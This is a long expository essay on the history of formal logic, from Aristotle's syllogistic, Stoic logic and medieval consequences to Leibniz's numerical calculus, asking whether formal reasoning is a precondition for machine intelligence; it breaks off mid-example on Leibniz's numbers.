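# Formal reasoning as a precondition for machine intelligence, from Aristotle's syllogisms to symbolic AI

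## The argument and the terms it uses

Formal logic is the study of inference by pattern. A logician checks how the sentences of an argument fit together, regardless of what they are about. Aristotle worked out the first system of this kind in the fourth century BC. Gottfried Leibniz tried to turn logic into calculation in the seventeenth century, George Boole and Gottlob Frege got much further in the nineteenth, and in 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that could carry out any step-by-step procedure on symbols. Twenty years later, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a computer program that proved theorems of logic. Their program belongs to symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to stored symbolic expressions.

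The history from Aristotle's syllogisms to symbolic AI may show that machines could become intelligent only because form alone is enough for reasoning. This reading combines claims that need different kinds of evidence, and it depends on a few words that logicians use more narrowly than other people do.

Take two short arguments, both adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*:

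- All toasters are made of gold. Everything made of gold is a time machine. So all toasters are time machines.
- All popes live at the Vatican. John Paul II lives at the Vatican. So John Paul II is a pope.

The first argument is ridiculous but valid. An inference is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true, whether or not they actually are. If toasters were gold and all gold things were time machines, every toaster would have to be a time machine. The second argument dates from John Paul II's lifetime, when all three of its sentences were true, but it is invalid. Swiss Guards also live at the Vatican, so replacing John Paul with a guard keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false.

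Truth is therefore a property of single sentences, whereas an argument is valid or invalid because of the step from its premises to its conclusion. The form of an argument is the pattern that remains when letters replace its subject-matter words, and its content is what those words were about. The toaster argument has the form "All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C", and every argument with that form is valid. The popes' argument has the form "All A are F; x is F; so x is an A", as does "All basketballs are round; the Earth is round; so the Earth is a basketball". A rule for judging inferences is content-independent if it gives the same result when only the subject matter changes.

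### From form to an intelligent machine

The argument that connects all this to AI has six steps.

1. Whether an inference is valid depends on its form.
2. Physical marks can have that form.
3. A machine can respond to marks without understanding them.
4. So a machine can infer.
5. Intelligence consists in inference, or needs it.
6. So a machine can be intelligent.

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson (2010), in his history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, gets from the first step to the fourth in about a page. He writes that the form of Aristotle's syllogism (an argument with two premises and three terms, like the one about toasters) is what matters for AI. The letters can stand for anything, so the choice of letters makes no difference. Once the terms of a particular problem replace them, one only has to "turn the crank" to get the conclusion. He adds the programmer's warning about garbage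 in, garbage out, because the procedure guarantees that the argument is valid but not that its premises are true.

Steps 2 and 3 are easiest to see in Turing's machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a processor that looks at one symbol at a time on a long tape. It can write a symbol, erase one, or move one place to the left or right. Its next action depends only on the symbol in front of it and its own current state, which is one of finitely many. The symbol's meaning has no effect on what the machine does. Such a machine can therefore apply any rule of inference that mentions only the shapes and order of signs. In *What Does It Mean to Say That Logic Is Formal?*, MacFarlane (2000) quotes the logician Kurt Gödel describing his own rules this way and saying that a machine, or a person who knew no mathematics, could apply them.

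Step 4 needs more support. A device that turns one row of marks into another has inferred something only if the marks stand for claims and the new row follows from the old one. MacFarlane makes this point against Rudolf Carnap, who for a time held that logic consisted only of rules for signs. Such a rule might classify one string as "a direct consequence" of another. MacFarlane objects that the rule would work exactly as before if "gabberdegock" replaced "direct consequence". It becomes a rule of inference once someone takes it as permission to infer. John Haugeland was optimistic that this someone need not be a person. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* paraphrases him, if you look after the syntax, the semantics will look after itself. That is a hope about well-built systems, and steps 1 to 3 don't establish it.

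Step 6 follows from step 5 only if intelligence consists in inference. If intelligence merely needs inference, a machine that infers has met one requirement out of an unknown number. Even the stronger version shows only that machines can be intelligent by this route. Calling formal reasoning a *precondition* of machine intelligence adds the claim that there is no other route.

### Three readings of "precondition"

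On the conceptual reading, mechanising inference requires rules that can be applied without reference to meaning. This is a claim about what a machine is, and one can assess it without knowing any history. For digital computers it looks safe, almost trivial. If only the present symbol and the present state affect what the machine does, then every rule it follows must be defined in terms of symbols and states. But that is true of every program a digital computer runs, including programs that make no use of logic, so the conceptual reading is well supported partly because it is a weak claim.

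The historical reading makes a causal claim that the study of form led to computers and to AI. Nilsson gives an account of this kind, in which Aristotle, Leibniz, Boole and Frege each supplied "clues" about how to mechanise reasoning, and Newell and Simon told a similar story. But Nilsson's chapter then moves on to neurons, psychology and evolution, so even a historian who puts logic first treats it as one source among several. Evidence about what people had read when they designed the machines and wrote the programs would settle the matter.

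On the constitutive reading, the boldest of the three, any intelligent system, including a human being, works by manipulating symbols according to their form. Philosophers have developed this view of humans into the classical computational theory of mind, whose defenders hold that reasoning and deciding are literally computations of roughly Turing's kind. Jerry Fodor added that the symbols are sentences in an inner language of thought, and that the mind stores them in memory and rearranges them by mechanical rules. Newell generalised beyond humans and held that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for thinking. A physical symbol system is a machine that builds, changes and interprets structures of physical symbols that can stand for things. The classical theory was orthodoxy in cognitive science for many years but has since come under pressure from rival theories.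 One clear case of an intelligent system that works some other way would refute the constitutive reading but not the other two.

None of the three implies another. Alchemy helped chemistry get started, but chemistry does not consist of alchemy. Conversely, engineers could in principle have built machines that operate on form alone without studying logic.

### What "formal" can mean

Philosophers use "formal" in many senses. *The Different Ways in which Logic is (said to be) Formal* (2011) lists eight, some about forms and some about rules. In his dissertation, MacFarlane largely tries to stop people from shifting from one sense to another. Four of the senses matter for the six steps.

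Logic is *schematic* in that it deals in patterns with blanks, all of whose instances are good inferences. The toasters illustrate this sense. MacFarlane objects that it settles nothing until someone decides which words stay fixed and what may go in the blanks. For example, the pattern of "All cats are animals; so some animals are cats" fails if the blanks can take a term that applies to nothing, such as "unicorn". The choice of fixed words also varies. "All" and "not" stay fixed and "toaster" is replaced by a blank, but only some logics keep "necessarily" fixed. Dutilh Novaes (2010), in *Reassessing logical hylomorphism and the demarcation of logical constants*, calls this separation of form from matter the Achilles' heel of the textbook view. Alfred Tarski, who gave the modern definition of logical consequence in 1936, wrote that he would not be surprised if the line proved more or less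 arbitrary.

A logic is *formalised* when the written signs alone determine whether a step is allowed. This is Gödel's sense of the word, and machine reasoning requires formalisation of this kind. The term describes how someone has treated a subject, so it can also apply to geometry or economics.

*Topic-neutral* means applicable to every subject matter. MacFarlane distinguishes different ideas within this term. One is that the laws of logic govern all thinking as such, as the rules of chess govern every move, whereas advice about endgames with two rooks applies only to those endgames. Another is that logic does not depend on which object is which. Swapping the cows and the chickens in a farmyard may make a true statement about "all chickens" false, but it cannot change whether "there are at least three things" is true.

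Last, some philosophers have held that logic is *empty of meaning*, with no content of its own and no information about the world. People confuse this with being formalised, but symbols can have meaning even when the rules for manipulating them ignore it, just as cheques still have payees when a bank clerk sorts them by serial number. By MacFarlane's account, Kant took logic to be both topic-neutral and empty. Frege agreed that it was topic-neutral but denied that it was empty. He held that the laws of logic govern all thought and are about the world in the same sense as the laws of physics, but use more general concepts.

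One of MacFarlane's examples is enough to pull the four senses apart:

- This substance turns litmus paper red. So this substance is an acid.

The litmus inference can be written as a rule that goes from any name followed by "turns litmus paper red" to the same name followed by "is an acid". The rule is schematic, since every instance of the pattern is a good inference. It is also formalised, since a program could apply it by matching letters, without any information about chemistry. But it is not topic-neutral, because it is useless outside chemistry, and it is not empty, because chemists had to do experiments to find out that it works.

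Steps 2 to 4 of the numbered argument require only formalised rules. A machine could draw inferences whose correctness depended on content, provided that somebody had written that content into the rules.

### The hidden premise

The litmus inference also seems to be a problem for step 1. It is a good inference, apparently because of facts about acids, but its form, "x is F; so x is G", is not valid.

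The standard reply is that the inference has an unstated premise, "Any substance that turns litmus paper red is an acid", and that it has a valid form once this premise is added. Logicians can work out what follows from the premise, but chemists have to find out whether it is true.

MacFarlane thinks this reply begs the question. In the ordinary sense of "follows", where one thing is a reason for another, the acid claim does follow from the litmus claim as it stands. He gives the example of a lawyer who calls a logician to dispute a chemist's testimony on that point. Someone who denies that the claim follows must be using "follows" in a special technical sense. Explaining that sense is the same task as explaining which inferences belong to logic, so the reply only restates the problem.

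That seems right, but litmus is not the hardest case for step 1. Acids might not have turned litmus red if the laws of nature had been different, so a defender can call the inference reliable but deny that it is valid. "My table is circular; so it is not square" is harder to dismiss, because no change in the laws of nature would produce a square circular table. One can still add the premise "nothing is both circular and square", but in a later essay, *Abelard's Argument for Formality*, MacFarlane asks what such an addition achieves in a similar case. "Snow is white; so snow is coloured" becomes formally valid with the extra premise that everything white is coloured, but nobody was less certain of the inference without it.

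A defender of step 1 needs the thesis that some inferences are valid because of their form alone, without relying on any fact about the world. Every instance of a pattern can be good without the pattern meeting this condition. For example, "X is a prime number greater than 2; so X is odd" is good for every X because of a fact about primes.

The earliest argument for the thesis that MacFarlane knows of comes from Peter Abelard in the twelfth century. Logicians of the time held that every inference holds because of some real relation between things, such as that of a species to its genus. Abelard pointed to syllogisms with false premises, such as "all men are stones, all stones are asses, so all men are asses." This inference is valid, but no real relation between men and stones could make it so. Its validity must therefore come from its construction alone. MacFarlane thinks the reasoning is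 good but relies on a premise nobody now accepts, that every fact consists in one thing's having a property or standing in a relation to another. Without that premise, "whenever all A are B and all B are C, all A are C" may itself be an extremely general fact about the world.

So the strong version of step 1 is an open philosophical question. A programmer needs only the weak version, that some patterns have only valid instances, and that version is not in doubt. For a programmer, the hidden-premise dispute is about whether to store the litmus fact as a sentence or build it in as a rule, and somebody has to write it down either way.

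### Formal systems

A *formal system* consists of signs, starting formulas and rules for producing new formulas. A person or machine can apply each rule without interpreting the signs. An *inference rule* allows a step from formulas of certain shapes to a formula of another shape. For example, one rule allows the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". A derivation is a finite chain of such steps. One can code the signs as numbers and the rules as computable operations on those numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Truth* (2006) explains, so that deriving a formula becomes arithmetic.

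A machine can follow formal rules that allow invalid inferences. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective called "tonk" with two rules: from "P", write "P tonk Q"; from "P tonk Q", write "Q". A machine could follow both rules and derive any sentence from any other. A formal system is *sound* if every inference it allows is valid. (Logicians also use "sound" in a different sense, for a single argument that is valid and has true premises.) Conversely, a system is *complete* if it has a derivation for every valid inference that its signs can express.

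A *decision procedure* is a method that answers yes or no to every question of a given kind in a finite number of steps. A system can be sound and complete without providing one. A machine can list the system's derivations one after another, and it will eventually reach a derivation of any valid inference. If the inference is invalid, however, the machine may search forever, and an observer can't tell whether a derivation is still to come. The logic of "and", "or" and "not" has a decision procedure, which is to try every combination of true and false. The full modern logic of "all" and "some" has none, though Aristotle's syllogistic is a small enough part of that logic to have one.

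## Aristotle's syllogistic

Most historians date the start of formal logic to Aristotle's *Prior Analytics*, though they disagree about what in the book makes it formal logic. Aristotle takes statements that link two terms, such as "man" and "animal", and asks which pairs of statements entail a conclusion. He goes through the pairs in turn, proving that some do and giving counterexamples for the rest. The proofs use only the pattern of the statements, while the counterexamples depend on facts about horses, stones and swans.

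### The parts of the system

Every statement in the system belongs to one of four types, which medieval logicians labelled with vowels.

| Vowel | Aristotle's wording | Usual English wording |
|---|---|---|
| a | A belongs to every B | All B are A |
| e | A belongs to no B | No B are A |
| i | A belongs to some B | Some B are A |
| o | A does not belong to every B | Some B are not A |

The two premises of a syllogism share a term, called the middle term, that does not appear in the conclusion. The position of the middle term determines the syllogism's *figure*. In the first figure, it is the subject of one premise and the predicate of the other. In the second, it is the predicate of both premises, and in the third, it is the subject of both. Later logicians added a fourth figure by splitting the first in two.

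Within a figure, a syllogism's *mood* is the combination of statement types in its premises and conclusion. Aristotle takes four first-figure moods as evident and calls them perfect, because the premises alone are enough to show that the conclusion follows. Their names come from a medieval mnemonic whose vowels give the types of the two premises and the conclusion, in that order.

- Barbara: All B are A; all C are B; so all C are A.
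- Celarent: No B are A; all C are B; so no C are A.
- Darii: All B are A; some C are B; so some C are A.
- Ferio: No B are A; some C are B; so some C are not A.

He does give a reason for accepting them, which is the meaning of "all" and "none". A term applies to all of a subject, he says, when nobody can find an instance of the subject to which the term does not apply. If you cannot find a man who is not an animal, or a Greek who is not a man, you will not find a Greek who is not an animal. *Aristotle's Theory of the Assertoric Syllogism* (2019) therefore describes the perfect moods as valid in virtue of the meaning of their logical words. ("Assertoric" means that the statements contain no "necessarily" or "possibly".)

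Aristotle also needs rules for swapping the two terms of a statement, which he calls conversion.

- From "No B are A", infer "No A are B".
- From "Some B are A", infer "Some A are B".
- From "All B are A", infer only "Some A are B".
- From "Some B are not A", infer nothing. Some animals are not men, but every man is an animal.

Aristotle proves the first rule by contradiction. Suppose that no B are A, but that some A, call it C, is a B. Then C is both a B and an A, which contradicts the supposition that no B are A.

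The third rule, used above to infer from cats to animals, seems to fail when B applies to nothing, as with unicorns. *Aristotle's Theory of the Assertoric Syllogism* defends the rule with a different reading, on which an affirmative statement is false if its subject term is empty. "All unicorns are animals" would then be false, so the rule would never lead from a truth to a falsehood.

### Reduction to the first figure

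The valid moods of the second and third figures are not evident, so Aristotle proves them by *reduction*, turning them into first-figure moods. An example of the second-figure mood Cesare is "No spiders are winged; all swallows are winged; so no swallows are spiders". With M for the middle term, the proof has four lines.

1. No N are M. (premise)
2. All X are M. (premise)
3. No M are N. (from line 1, by conversion)
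4. No X are N. (from lines 3 and 2, by Celarent)

Each line is either a premise or the result of a rule, and a reader can check it without knowing what M, N and X stand for. The modern layout adds very little to Aristotle's version, which goes through the same steps in the same order in two sentences.

Baroco, also in the second figure, cannot be reduced to the first figure by conversion. Its premises are "All N are M" and "Some X are not M". The second does not convert. The first converts only to "Some M are N", which leaves two "some" premises, and nothing follows from these in the first figure. So Aristotle assumes that the conclusion is false and derives a contradiction.

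1. All N are M. (premise)
2. Some X are not M. (premise)
3. All X are N. (assumption, the opposite of the desired conclusion)
4. All X are M. (from lines 1 and 3, by Barbara)
5. Line 4 contradicts line 2, so the assumption is false, and some X are not N.

The medieval names contain instructions for these proofs. The first letter gives the perfect mood to use, so Cesare goes to Celarent and Baroco to Barbara. An "s" after a vowel means to convert that statement, an "m" means to swap the premises, and a "c" after a vowel means to prove the mood by contradicting that premise. A student who had learned the code could produce the proof of any mood from its name, without thinking about the terms. The code was already a procedure on signs, though medieval logicians devised it for students to memorise.

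Aristotle then cuts the starting points from four to two. To prove Darii, he assumes its conclusion is false, which means that no C are A. Together with the premise "All B are A", this gives "No C are B" by the second-figure mood Camestres, which contradicts the other premise, "Some C are B". Camestres itself reduces to Celarent. A similar argument proves Ferio, so the system needs only Barbara and Celarent, plus conversion and proof by contradiction.

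The number of valid syllogisms depends on what one counts. Aristotle mainly asked which pairs of premises yield a conclusion, and his main chapters list 14 moods, four in the first figure, four in the second and six in the third. He adds two more in the following chapter. Later logicians counted complete schemes, each with a fixed conclusion. Each of the three statements can be any of four types, which gives 64 combinations, or 256 across the four figures. Traditional logic accepts 24 of them, six in each figure, a list short enough for researchers in 2026 to use as a lookup table. The eight not among Aristotle's 16 draw a weaker or reversed conclusion from premises he had already counted. One, for example, concludes only "Some C are A" where Barbara gives "All C are A".

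### Rejecting a pair of premises

The first figure has 16 possible premise pairs, and only four of them yield a perfect mood. Aristotle has to show that the other 12 do not yield a conclusion about C and A in that order. He rejects one of these pairs, "All B are A; no C are B", with two lists of terms, *animal, man, horse* and *animal, man, stone*.

| | A = animal, B = man, C = horse | A = animal, B = man, C = stone |
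|---|---|---|
| All B are A | All men are animals: true | All men are animals: true |
| No C are B | No horses are men: true | No stones are men: true |
| How C and A are related | All horses are animals | No stones are animals |

Both lists make the premises true. The horses rule out the two negative conclusions, "No C are A" and "Some C are not A", because all horses are animals. The stones rule out the two affirmative conclusions, "All C are A" and "Some C are A", so no conclusion follows from the premises. A single list could not rule out all four, since the horses alone are compatible with "All C are A".

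Aristotle noticed a limit to this method. He uses his lists to test only conclusions with C as the subject, but these premises do yield a conclusion with A as the subject, "Some A are not C". (Some animals are not horses, and some animals are not stones.) This is one of the two moods he adds later.

In one case Aristotle cannot find the terms he wants. The second-figure premises are "No N are M; some X are not M", and he needs an example in which all X are N. No such example exists if some X are also M, because the first premise prevents those X from being N. He gets round this by pointing out that "Some X are not M" is also true when no X are M. He has already used *line, animal, man* to show that the stronger premises "No N are M; no X are M" do not rule out "All X are N", since no animals are lines, no men are lines, and all men are animals. The same example shows that the weaker premises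 do not rule it out either.

Aristotle shows that a form is invalid by choosing concrete terms for which the premises are in fact true and the conclusion false. *Aristotle's Theory of the Assertoric Syllogism* stresses that he never asks the reader to imagine a world in which, say, no horse is white.

The pair of premises is bad for every subject matter, and examples from arithmetic show this as well as examples from zoology. All multiples of four are even, and no odd number is a multiple of four. Twice an odd number is never a multiple of four either. Yet odd numbers are never even, while twice an odd number always is. Showing that a pair is bad, however, requires terms that mean something, because Barbara, Celarent and the conversion rules only show what follows. If a conclusion can't be derived from them, it may not follow, or the rules may be too weak. The rules of proof are therefore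 only the machine-like half of Aristotle's theory.

### What makes it formal

The *Prior Analytics* is clearly schematic, since it uses patterns with blanks, and clearly topic-neutral. Neither feature explains why formal logic should begin with this book. Aristotle's earlier *Topics*, a handbook for debaters, starts from the same definition of a deduction, yet historians do not usually count it as formal logic.

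In *The Beginnings of Formal Logic*, Malink (2015) examines what distinguishes Aristotle's syllogistic from the methods of argument in his *Topics*. Both apply to any subject, so topic-neutrality does not distinguish them. The syllogistic's use of the letters A, B and C seems a more promising answer. Malink quotes Jan Łukasiewicz, the Polish logician who revived the study of the syllogistic in the twentieth century, who called the letters "one of Aristotle's greatest inventions". Gisela Striker, a translator of the *Prior Analytics*, regards them as the crucial innovation that makes the syllogistic a formal system.

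Malink disagrees, with two thought experiments. Under a debating rule in the *Topics*, a genus applies to whatever its species applies to. Aristotle could have written this with letters, as "if A is a genus of B, and B applies to C, then A applies to C." The rule would be the same, and nobody would call the *Topics* formal logic because of the letters. Conversely, Aristotle could have written the *Prior Analytics* without letters. In fact, he first introduces Barbara in words, as the case where the last term is in the middle one "as in a whole" and the middle is likewise in the first, and only then restates it with letters.

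What separates the two books, on Malink's account, is that the *Prior Analytics* requires an argument to state every premise it needs. In the *Topics*, Aristotle accepts this as a deduction:

- Opposites are studied by the same science. Contraries are opposites. So contraries are studied by the same science.

The first premise omits the word "all", but both debaters take it to mean "all opposites". In the *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle no longer takes account of what the speaker meant. He rejects an argument of the same kind, "Pleasure is good; musical pleasure is pleasure; so musical pleasure is good", because the speaker has not said "all pleasure".

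He is just as strict about whole premises. In a proof about the base angles of an isosceles triangle, a geometer subtracts equal angles from equal angles and infers that the remainders are equal. The conclusion follows necessarily, but Aristotle does not count the argument as a deduction unless the geometer also states that equals taken from equals always leave equals. Malink points out that Euclid's proof of the same theorem fails this test, because Euclid relies on an axiom that he stated earlier but does not repeat. More than two thousand years later, Frege made much the same complaint about Euclid's unstated premises. By Aristotle's standard, the litmus inference is also not a deduction until someone adds the premise about acids.

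But requiring an argument to state all its premises is useless without a way to tell when it has done so. Aristotle's list of moods provides one, since by his standard an argument that fits a valid mood has all the premises it needs. Some ancient logicians objected that even "All animals are mortal; all humans are animals; so all humans are mortal" lacks a premise, namely that *if* all animals are mortal and all humans are animals, then all humans are mortal. Malink concedes that Aristotle may have no good explanation of why they are wrong to require more than his standard does.

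Malink's thought experiments seem to show that the letters are notation and not the theory. A weaker version of the opposing view may still hold. Malink grants that the letters are an effective way to set aside what particular words mean, and a rule about wholes and middles in ordinary prose is much harder to apply by matching signs. Explicit premises matter more than letters for understanding what formal logic is, but both matter for building a machine, since it has no tacit understanding and needs signs it can compare.

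Aristotle's system still relies on the reader to detect ambiguous words. "All circles are geometrical figures; Homer's poem is a circle; so Homer's poem is a geometrical figure" has true premises in Greek, where the word for "circle" also applied to poetry. A device that compared words would accept the argument. Aristotle excludes such arguments by requiring each premise to affirm or deny one thing of one thing, but only someone who understands a premise can tell whether it meets that requirement.

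### Why the Stoics came closer to a machine

The syllogistic is not formalised, because one cannot tell from the written signs alone whether a step is allowed. Aristotle uses "A belongs to all B", "A is predicated of all B" and "B is in A as a whole" interchangeably. He never gives a closed list of permitted wordings, and any wording with the right meaning will do. Łukasiewicz (1951), in *Logical form*, an extract from his book on the syllogistic, notes that Aristotle's examples do not match his own formulas. The formula is "B belongs to all A", but the example is "All medicine is science", so replacing the letters with words does not produce the example.

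The Stoics, a rival school founded around 300 BC, did insist on exact wording. They accepted this as a syllogism, with whole sentences in place of the letters:

- If a, then b. But a. Therefore b.

The Stoics took "If a, then b" and "a entails b" to mean the same thing. Yet when the second replaced the first in a syllogism, they still considered the argument valid but no longer considered it a syllogism. To check a Stoic syllogism, one therefore looks at the expressions and their arrangement. Łukasiewicz explains that this matters because we can see whether two strings of words are the same but cannot inspect two thoughts that way. If a rule requires the two occurrences of "a" to look identical, a reader can check it without knowing what "a" means. Łukasiewicz summarizes Aristotle's logic as "formal without being formalistic" and Stoic logic as both.

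Followers of Aristotle thought that the Stoics had misunderstood deduction. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle's logic around 200 AD, replied that a deduction consists in what the words signify and not in the words. This is at least as plausible as the Stoic view as an account of why an argument is good, but it would be useless as a specification for a machine.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic*, Stoic logic was more celebrated than Aristotle's in the centuries after his death, but Aristotle's became dominant in later antiquity. Medieval and early modern logicians inherited mainly Aristotle's system, which was less formalised and less suited to a machine. This complicates any account in which each generation brought logic closer to the computer, because the Stoics had already reached an important part of formalisation and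 most of their successors did not keep it.

Aristotle made no claims about machines in his syllogistic. He opens the *Prior Analytics* by giving its subject as demonstration, or proof in the sciences, and he requires the premises of a demonstration to be true and to come from the first principles of the science in question. The syllogistic serves as a test for arguments that people put forward. He does not say that a device could apply the test, that reasoning can do without understanding, or that thinking consists of syllogisms. The etymology of the Greek word *sullogismos* is no evidence that anyone had calculating machines in mind. The word comes from a verb that meant "reckon up" or "compute", as Robin Smith explains in the notes to his 1989 translation of the *Prior Analytics*, but Aristotle did not coin it, and Plato had already used it for drawing conclusions in an argument.

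### How logic came to be called formal

Aristotle made the distinction between form and matter famous, but he did not call his logic formal. In *The Origins of Logical Hylomorphism*, MacFarlane (2012) finds only one place where Aristotle applies the distinction to logic. There Aristotle says that the premises are the *matter* of the conclusion, as stones are the matter of a house. This is unrelated to the idea of logical form as a pattern with blanks to fill in.

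Alexander's commentaries are the earliest surviving texts to use "form" and "matter" in their familiar logical sense. He compares a syllogistic figure to a mould that can shape different materials, and says Aristotle used letters to show that the conclusion does not depend on the matter. MacFarlane thinks Alexander inherited this vocabulary from an earlier follower of Aristotle, because Alexander uses it as if his readers already knew it.

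Alexander had trouble saying where form ends. He held that "A is greater than B; B is greater than C; so A is greater than C" is a good argument because of its matter, and that it needs an unstated universal premise. Aristotle's four statement types cannot express the argument as it stands. Alexander's opponents, probably late Stoics, argued that Aristotle's own syllogisms have the same defect. Alexander answered that a real syllogism must have a universal premise, but MacFarlane objects that this assumes the point in dispute. Łukasiewicz agrees with the opponents that the arguments are alike. "Belongs to all" and "is greater than" are both transitive relations, so Barbara and the argument about size are cases of one general law. The physician Galen, who lived at about the same time as Alexander, accepted both kinds of argument. As MacFarlane reads him, Galen thought that one could always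 state a further axiom behind an argument, but that past a certain point doing so is pedantry.

In the twelfth century Abelard, who held that syllogisms are valid by their construction alone, divided entailments into perfect and imperfect ones. In MacFarlane's account, the step from "every man is an animal" and "every animal is alive" to "every man is alive" is perfect. Without the second premise it is imperfect, because it then depends on the nature of animals. For Abelard, an entailment could hold for all terms without being perfect. "If it is alive, it is alive" holds whatever term replaces "alive", yet he denied that it is perfect in its construction, because it lacks the premise "everything that is alive is alive".

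Fourteenth-century logicians dropped that subtlety and gave the distinction the name it still has. John Buridan called a consequence *formal* if it holds for all terms in the same form, and *material* if it does not, which is very close to the modern definition. MacFarlane's example of a material consequence from this tradition is "A man runs; so an animal runs", which fails if one replaces "man" with "horse" and "animal" with "wood". In England, however, William of Ockham and Walter Burley used the same words differently. They called a consequence formal if the premise was relevant to the conclusion, and material if it held only because the premise was impossible or the conclusion necessary. None of the continental logicians explained why the distinction between form and matter was worth making, perhaps because nobody was disputing it any more.

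In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant held that logic itself, and not just the validity of particular inferences, concerns only the understanding and its form. Stang (2014), in *Kant, Bolzano, and the Formality of Logic*, reports that MacFarlane and Sandra Lapointe both consider this doctrine original to Kant and find nobody before him in the Leibnizian tradition who held it. The older sources do not refute this, because Alexander and Buridan were classifying inferences, not saying what logic is about. The closest thing to a precedent is a remark by Ammonius, a later Greek commentator, that logic taken apart from things consists of "empty rules". MacFarlane himself sees in this remark a hint of the view that logic is formal.

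By 1837 the doctrine was so common in textbooks that Bernard Bolzano, a Bohemian logician, complained about it. He accepted that logic studies whole classes of propositions that share a pattern, in which some parts can be replaced while the rest stay the same. If Kant's followers meant anything more by "form", he wrote, they had not explained it. Stang argues that Kant did mean more. On his reading, Kantian logic describes what makes the capacity for thought what it is, and it follows from this that valid inferences remain valid when their terms are changed.

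Łukasiewicz wrote that he did not understand the expression "form of thought", since thoughts have no extension and therefore no shape, and he pointed out that the *Prior Analytics* does not contain one psychological term. If he is right about the text, we cannot trace to Aristotle the constitutive reading, on which intelligence itself consists in handling symbols by their form. Kant would be a more plausible source, because he tied logical form to the nature of thinking.

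## Leibniz's arithmetic for syllogisms, 1679

A century before Kant, Leibniz tried to put the syllogism to more practical use by turning it into arithmetic. Part of the idea came from Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Catalan writer who wrote basic terms such as goodness, greatness and wisdom around the rims of discs of different sizes. He fastened the discs together at the centre so that anyone could turn them and read off new combinations. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes added the claim that all reasoning is reckoning. Leibniz admired both ideas but not what Llull and Hobbes had done with them. In a manuscript quoted in *Leibniz’s Algorithmic Interpretation of Lullus’ Art* (Fleckenstein, 1967), he complained that Llull's terms were good for talking about truth but not for detecting it. Hobbes never put his claim to use, according to *The Combinatory* (Couturat, 2012), a chapter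 of a book on Leibniz's logic first published in French in 1901. Leibniz wanted a universal notation, with a sign for every simple idea and compound signs showing the parts of each complex idea. Rules of reasoning would then become rules for rearranging signs. Two philosophers who disagreed would say "Let us calculate!" and pick up their pens, perhaps with a friend as referee.

Leibniz thought this would work because a fallacy would show up as an error in the calculation, which anyone can spot. *The Universal Characteristic* (Couturat, 2012) recounts how he compared his approach with René Descartes's published rules of method. Leibniz wrote that those rules were like telling someone who has to cross a bridge at night to walk straight ahead, whereas he wanted to put up railings. He later had one modest success with strict form, in a dispute about physics with Denis Papin. By Leibniz's account,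 which Couturat (2012) reports in *Syllogistic*, the two men had not even understood each other before they wrote out their arguments as syllogisms, but they agreed by the twelfth or thirteenth. Leibniz also complained that Papin's written summary of the exchange was inaccurate.

### From one number to two

In the spring of 1679 Leibniz tried using numbers as signs for concepts. Glashoff, in *On Leibniz’ Characteristic Numbers*, counts nine manuscripts and three schemes. The schemes all start from an idea Leibniz had published in 1666, that a complex concept is like a product and its parts are like factors. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "man", meaning rational animal, is 6. "All men are animals" is true because 2 divides 6. The narrower term has the larger number because, although there are fewer men than animals, the concept of a man has more parts.

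Leibniz had more trouble with "some." In his first scheme, "Some S are P" is true when either term's number divides the other's. His own example contradicts this rule. Men are both animals and rational, so some animals are rational, but neither 2, the number for "animal," nor 3, the number for "rational," divides the other. In the second scheme, "Some S are P" is true when the two numbers have a common multiple. Any two numbers have one, their product, so "Some men are stones" comes out true and every statement of the form "No S are P" comes out false.

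Leibniz also considered using negative numbers, such as −6 for "non-man". He gave this up because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so a concept with two negative parts would get the same number as one with the corresponding positive parts. In his third scheme, every term has two ordinary numbers.

### The rules

The two numbers of a term may not have a common factor greater than 1. Leibniz wrote "wise" as +20 −21 and "pious" as +10 −3. The plus and minus signs are only labels for the first and second number, so +10 −3 does not mean 7. The four types of statement have these conditions:

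| Statement | True when |
|---|---|
| All B are A | A's first number divides B's first, and A's second divides B's second |
| No B are A | A's first number and B's second have a common factor above 1, or A's second and B's first do |
| Some B are A | The condition for "No B are A" fails |
| Some B are not A | The condition for "All B are A" fails |

With Leibniz's numbers, all the wise are pious, because 10 divides 20 and 3 divides 21.

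The condition for "all" has an obvious motive, but the one for "no" looks arbitrary. Weiss (2026), in *The Best of All Possible Leibnizian Completeness Theorems*, thinks Leibniz probably arrived at it ad hoc while repairing his earlier attempts. But it can be explained by treating the prime factors of a concept's first number as features the concept includes, and those of its second number as features it excludes. All B are A if B includes everything A includes and excludes everything A excludes. No B are A if one of the concepts includes something the other excludes. The ban on common factors prevents a concept from including and excluding the same feature.

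On this reading, "Some B are A" means only that the two concepts are compatible, so it can be true even if no B that is an A exists. This is not what "some" ordinarily means, but it fits Leibniz's view, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, that logic deals with all possible individuals and not just the actual ones. It also gives him another way to solve the unicorn problem, because "All unicorns are animals" then does entail "Some animals are unicorns", provided that the concept of a unicorn does not contradict itself.

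The arithmetic confirms that "All B are A" implies "Some B are A". Suppose that "All B are A" is true but "Some B are A" is false because A's first number and B's second have a common factor. A's first number divides B's first, so B's two numbers share that factor, which the rules forbid. The same argument applies if A's second number and B's first have a common factor. Weiss points out that Leibniz argued for this inference from one numerical example, which cannot prove a general rule, but his reasoning works for any numbers.

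### Proving and refuting by division

Here is Barbara, with numbers chosen for illustration: animal (2, 3), human (10, 21) and Greek (110, 273).

- All humans are animals: 10 ÷ 2 = 5 and 21 ÷ 3 = 7.
- All Greeks are human: 110 ÷ 10 = 11 and 273 ÷ 21 = 13.
- So all Greeks are animals: 110 ÷ 2 = 55 and 273 ÷ 3 = 91.

The last two divisions had to leave no remainder, since 55 is 5 × 11 and 91 is 7 × 13. If one number divides a second and the second divides a third, the first divides the third, so Barbara holds for every choice of numbers.

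The argument "All A are M; all B are M; so all A are B" is invalid, since all cats and all dogs are animals, but cats are not dogs. Let M be (2, 3), A be (10, 3) and B be (2, 21).

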